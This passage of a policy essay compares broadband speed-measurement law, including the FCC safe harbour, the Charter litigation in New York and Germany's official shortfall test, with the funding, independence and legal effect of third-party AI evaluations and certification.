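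No federal programme has replaced the panel. Companies that build networks with money from the main federal broadband grant programme will have to test them. Bryan Darr of Ookla expects them to test between 5 and 50 locations per area, as in an earlier subsidy programme. He wants states to pay for wider testing, which Ookla sells, but he is right that the federal requirement won't cover the rest of a company's network.

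### Charter's defence and the New York rulings

While the panel was running, its results could help a provider meet its legal duties. The FCC's 2010 transparency rule required providers to disclose accurate information about their service, including expected and actual speeds, but didn't prescribe one way to measure them. In 2011 the FCC created a disclosure safe harbour, which let a provider satisfy the rule by publishing its average speeds from the programme for weeknights between 7 and 11 p.m. In 2015 it added a second safe harbour for providers that used a standard consumer label. Providers could also use the panel's results to show that they had met the speed requirements of two rural subsidy programmes.

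Charter relied on the safe harbour when New York sued over Time Warner Cable's advertising. It argued that the company had promised speeds "up to" a maximum, and that the FCC's results regularly showed average speeds at or above that figure. Charter said New York couldn't call speed claims deceptive when they rested on a method the FCC had approved.

New York also cited the FCC's tests, along with Charter's own tests and one that Charter recommended to customers. Both sides could use the FCC's programme because Charter cited broad averages, while the state cited customers on particular plans who got much less.

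Charter first moved the case to federal court, arguing that federal law left no room for the state's claims. In April 2017 the federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court. In February 2018 Sherwood, the state judge, refused to dismiss it. Congress had expressly preserved state remedies in its communications law, and the FCC couldn't override them without authority from Congress.

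Sherwood also found that the safe harbour covered only a provider's official disclosures. The FCC itself had warned in 2015 that a provider couldn't defend an inaccurate advertisement by pointing to an accurate disclosure elsewhere. For example, a company might truthfully disclose that customers on its 100 Mbps plan average 101 Mbps. Its advertisements would still be inaccurate if they promised 100 Mbps "without slowdowns" and some neighbourhoods got 60 Mbps every evening.

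The words "up to" weren't a sufficient defense for the advertisements either. Sherwood cited an earlier New York case in which a company had advertised credit limits of up to $2,500, while many customers got less than $400. The court there had decided that a reasonable customer would think they were likely to get the advertised amount.

Neither ruling established that Charter had deceived anyone. Sherwood had to assume the state's allegations were true, because the only question at that stage was whether the case could continue. Charter settled in December 2018 for $174.2 million. Of this, $62.5 million was refunds to more than 700,000 customers, who got between $75 and $150 each. Most of the rest was free streaming and premium channels, counted at retail prices, so the settlement probably cost Charter less than $174.2 million. Charter also agreed to support its future speed claims with regular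 tests.

### A test that can lower the bill

The European Union lets customers use measurements against a provider. Its open internet regulation of 2015 requires a home internet contract to state minimum, normal and maximum speeds. If a monitoring tool certified by the national regulator finds a significant gap between promised and actual service, and the gap is continuous or recurring, the law treats the provider as having broken the contract. National law then determines what the customer can claim. The regulation doesn't require countries to certify a tool, so the strength of this right depends on where the customer lives.

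Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, offers an official desktop app for the purpose. Since December 2021, German customers whose service falls short have been able to pay less or end the contract without notice. To prove a shortfall, a customer connects a computer to the router by cable and runs 30 tests over three days. The connection fails if any of the following is true:

- It doesn't reach 90% of the maximum speed at least once on at least two of the days.
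- Fewer than 90% of the tests reach the normal speed.
- The speed falls below the minimum on at least two of the days.

Suppose a €40 contract promises a maximum of 100 Mbps, a normal speed of 80 and a minimum of 50. The best results on the three days are 72, 88 and 93 Mbps, only 12 of the 30 tests reach 80, and the speed falls below 50 on one day. The connection passes the third condition but fails the first two, so the customer has a claim.

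How much the customer should get back is less clear. German law reduces the price in proportion to the shortfall but doesn't specify which of the three speeds to measure it against. If the tests average 68 Mbps, the shortfall is 15% of the normal speed, worth €6 a month, or 32% of the maximum speed, worth €12.80. The official test can prove that the provider broke the contract, but the two sides may still disagree about how much to reduce the price.

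The FCC's safe harbour gave legal weight to an average over many customers, which a provider could use to defend itself. The German test gives weight to one customer's results, and good service in another city can't offset them. People who choose to run tests may not be typical customers, but this matters little when each customer's results are used only to judge that customer's own service. It does matter if someone pools the results to judge the whole network.

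### Who pays for AI measurement

Organizations that measure AI systems also have conflicts of interest. LMArena, renamed Arena in January 2026, started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company in 2025, raised $100 million from investors and began selling evaluations to AI developers. It therefore earns money from some of the companies it publicly ranks, much as SamKnows did from broadband providers. Artificial Analysis, which compares models and hosts, sells subscriptions and private testing to customers that include AI companies. It says these companies can't pay for a better place in its public results.

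Nonprofits can avoid selling services to the companies they test, but they still need money and access. METR relies on donations and has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Credits create a smaller conflict of interest than fees, but a company could withdraw them.

A nonprofit can also take a developer's money for a test and leave readers unaware of it. Epoch AI, a research group, built FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, with funding from OpenAI. Its contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model on the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch later arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems.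 Nobody has shown that the funding inflated o3's score. But not all of the mathematicians who contributed problems knew who was paying for them, and readers couldn't take the funding into account until it was disclosed. Google's role in M-Lab, by contrast, was public from the start.

Governments don't need the companies' money, but they have interests of their own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. When the center published an unfavourable evaluation of China's DeepSeek models in September 2025, the commerce secretary used it to argue for American AI. The findings may well be right, but other testers should repeat them, just as they would repeat a company's tests of its rival. The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded but has depended on developers' cooperation to test models before release. In May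 2024 it published results for five models identified only by colour, so readers couldn't tell which company had made each one.

Some policymakers would also have the state license private verifiers. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer would probably pay its own verifier, as companies pay their financial auditors.

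| Measurer | Main source of money | Owner | Are the measured companies customers? | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Investors and sales of evaluations | Private company | Yes | Arena, though results for unreleased models can stay private |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscriptions and private testing | Private company | Some are | The company for its public rankings, clients for private work |
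| METR | Donations | Nonprofit | No | METR, subject to redactions agreed for confidential evidence |
| UK and US government institutes | Taxes | Government | No | The government, within its agreements with developers |
| Licensed verifiers (proposed) | Probably fees from developers | Private organisations | Yes | The licensing law or the contract |

An experiment in another industry suggests that who pays for a measurement can matter a great deal. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and other economists randomly selected some factories for a different system, in which auditors were assigned at random, got a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles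 in the air, when the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging an AI system. Still, the experiment is much better evidence than a conflict-of-interest policy. A licensing law could copy its design by collecting fees from all developers and assigning the verifiers itself.

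### What the law does with an outside test of AI

An outside test can already serve as evidence under ordinary consumer law. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Workado of deceptive advertising. Workado had promoted its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general text. The company agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence. The case didn't require a special AI law because Workado had advertised a figure that others could check.

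Texas used its consumer law in a similar way in 2024 against Pieces Technologies, which sold AI summaries of patients' records to hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination" rate below one in 100,000. The state's attorney general said that rate was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them.

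New York City goes further for some automated hiring tools. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law that forbids employers to use them unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, but the law sets no limit on how much bias the audit may find. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. When researchers from Cornell University and other organisations checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the rest were breaking the law or had no tool that it covered.

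California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. It doesn't require an outside audit, but it forbids materially false statements about those risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An evaluator's findings could therefore help prove that a published statement was false.

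The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine the models' developers. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a serious risk, which can lead to an evaluation. An outside team's results could prompt such an alert, but they don't oblige the Commission to act.

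None of these laws gives a customer's test of a chatbot the effect that German law gives an internet speed test. Such a rule would be hard to write because AI companies rarely promise a measurable level of quality. German internet contracts state three speeds, while a chatbot's terms usually include a warning that its answers may be wrong. Business contracts sometimes promise that an endpoint will be available a certain percentage of the time, and a certified test could check that. For accuracy or refusals, a regulator would first have to make companies state a figure and define how to measure it.

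### Whether a certificate could become a shield

The AI Act already has something like the FCC's safe harbour. Developers can rely on the EU's code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the Act, until formal technical standards replace it. The code is a sensible way to make vague duties workable, but following it doesn't settle whether an advertisement misled a customer.

California's bill would have given certification a much wider effect than the FCC's safe harbour, which concerned what providers had to disclose. As introduced, the bill would have provided a defence against lawsuits over injuries or damage caused by a certified model. Supporters argued that developers needed a strong reason to submit to voluntary certification. That is a fair point, since the FCC's panel also had to offer companies something in return for joining. But if a verifier missed a danger and certified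 the model, people injured as a result could have found it harder to win in court. The bill stalled in committee in 2025.

A federal disclosure rule could also limit what states can do. In December 2025 President Trump directed the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The New York rulings suggest that the FCC would need authority from Congress, and that a company could comply with a disclosure standard and still make false claims in its advertisements. Congress could remove both obstacles by passing a law broad enough to cover state false-advertising claims as well.

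AI products also change so often that it is hard to keep a certificate up to date. Suppose a verifier certifies a chatbot in January after finding dangerous errors in 1% of its medical answers. In April the company adds web search and the rate rises to 4%. If the certificate covers whatever is sold under the product's name, it could still protect the company when someone follows bad advice in June. If it covers only the January configuration, it protects the company only for answers that configuration gave. The company should have to prove which configuration gave the answer, because the customer usually can't.
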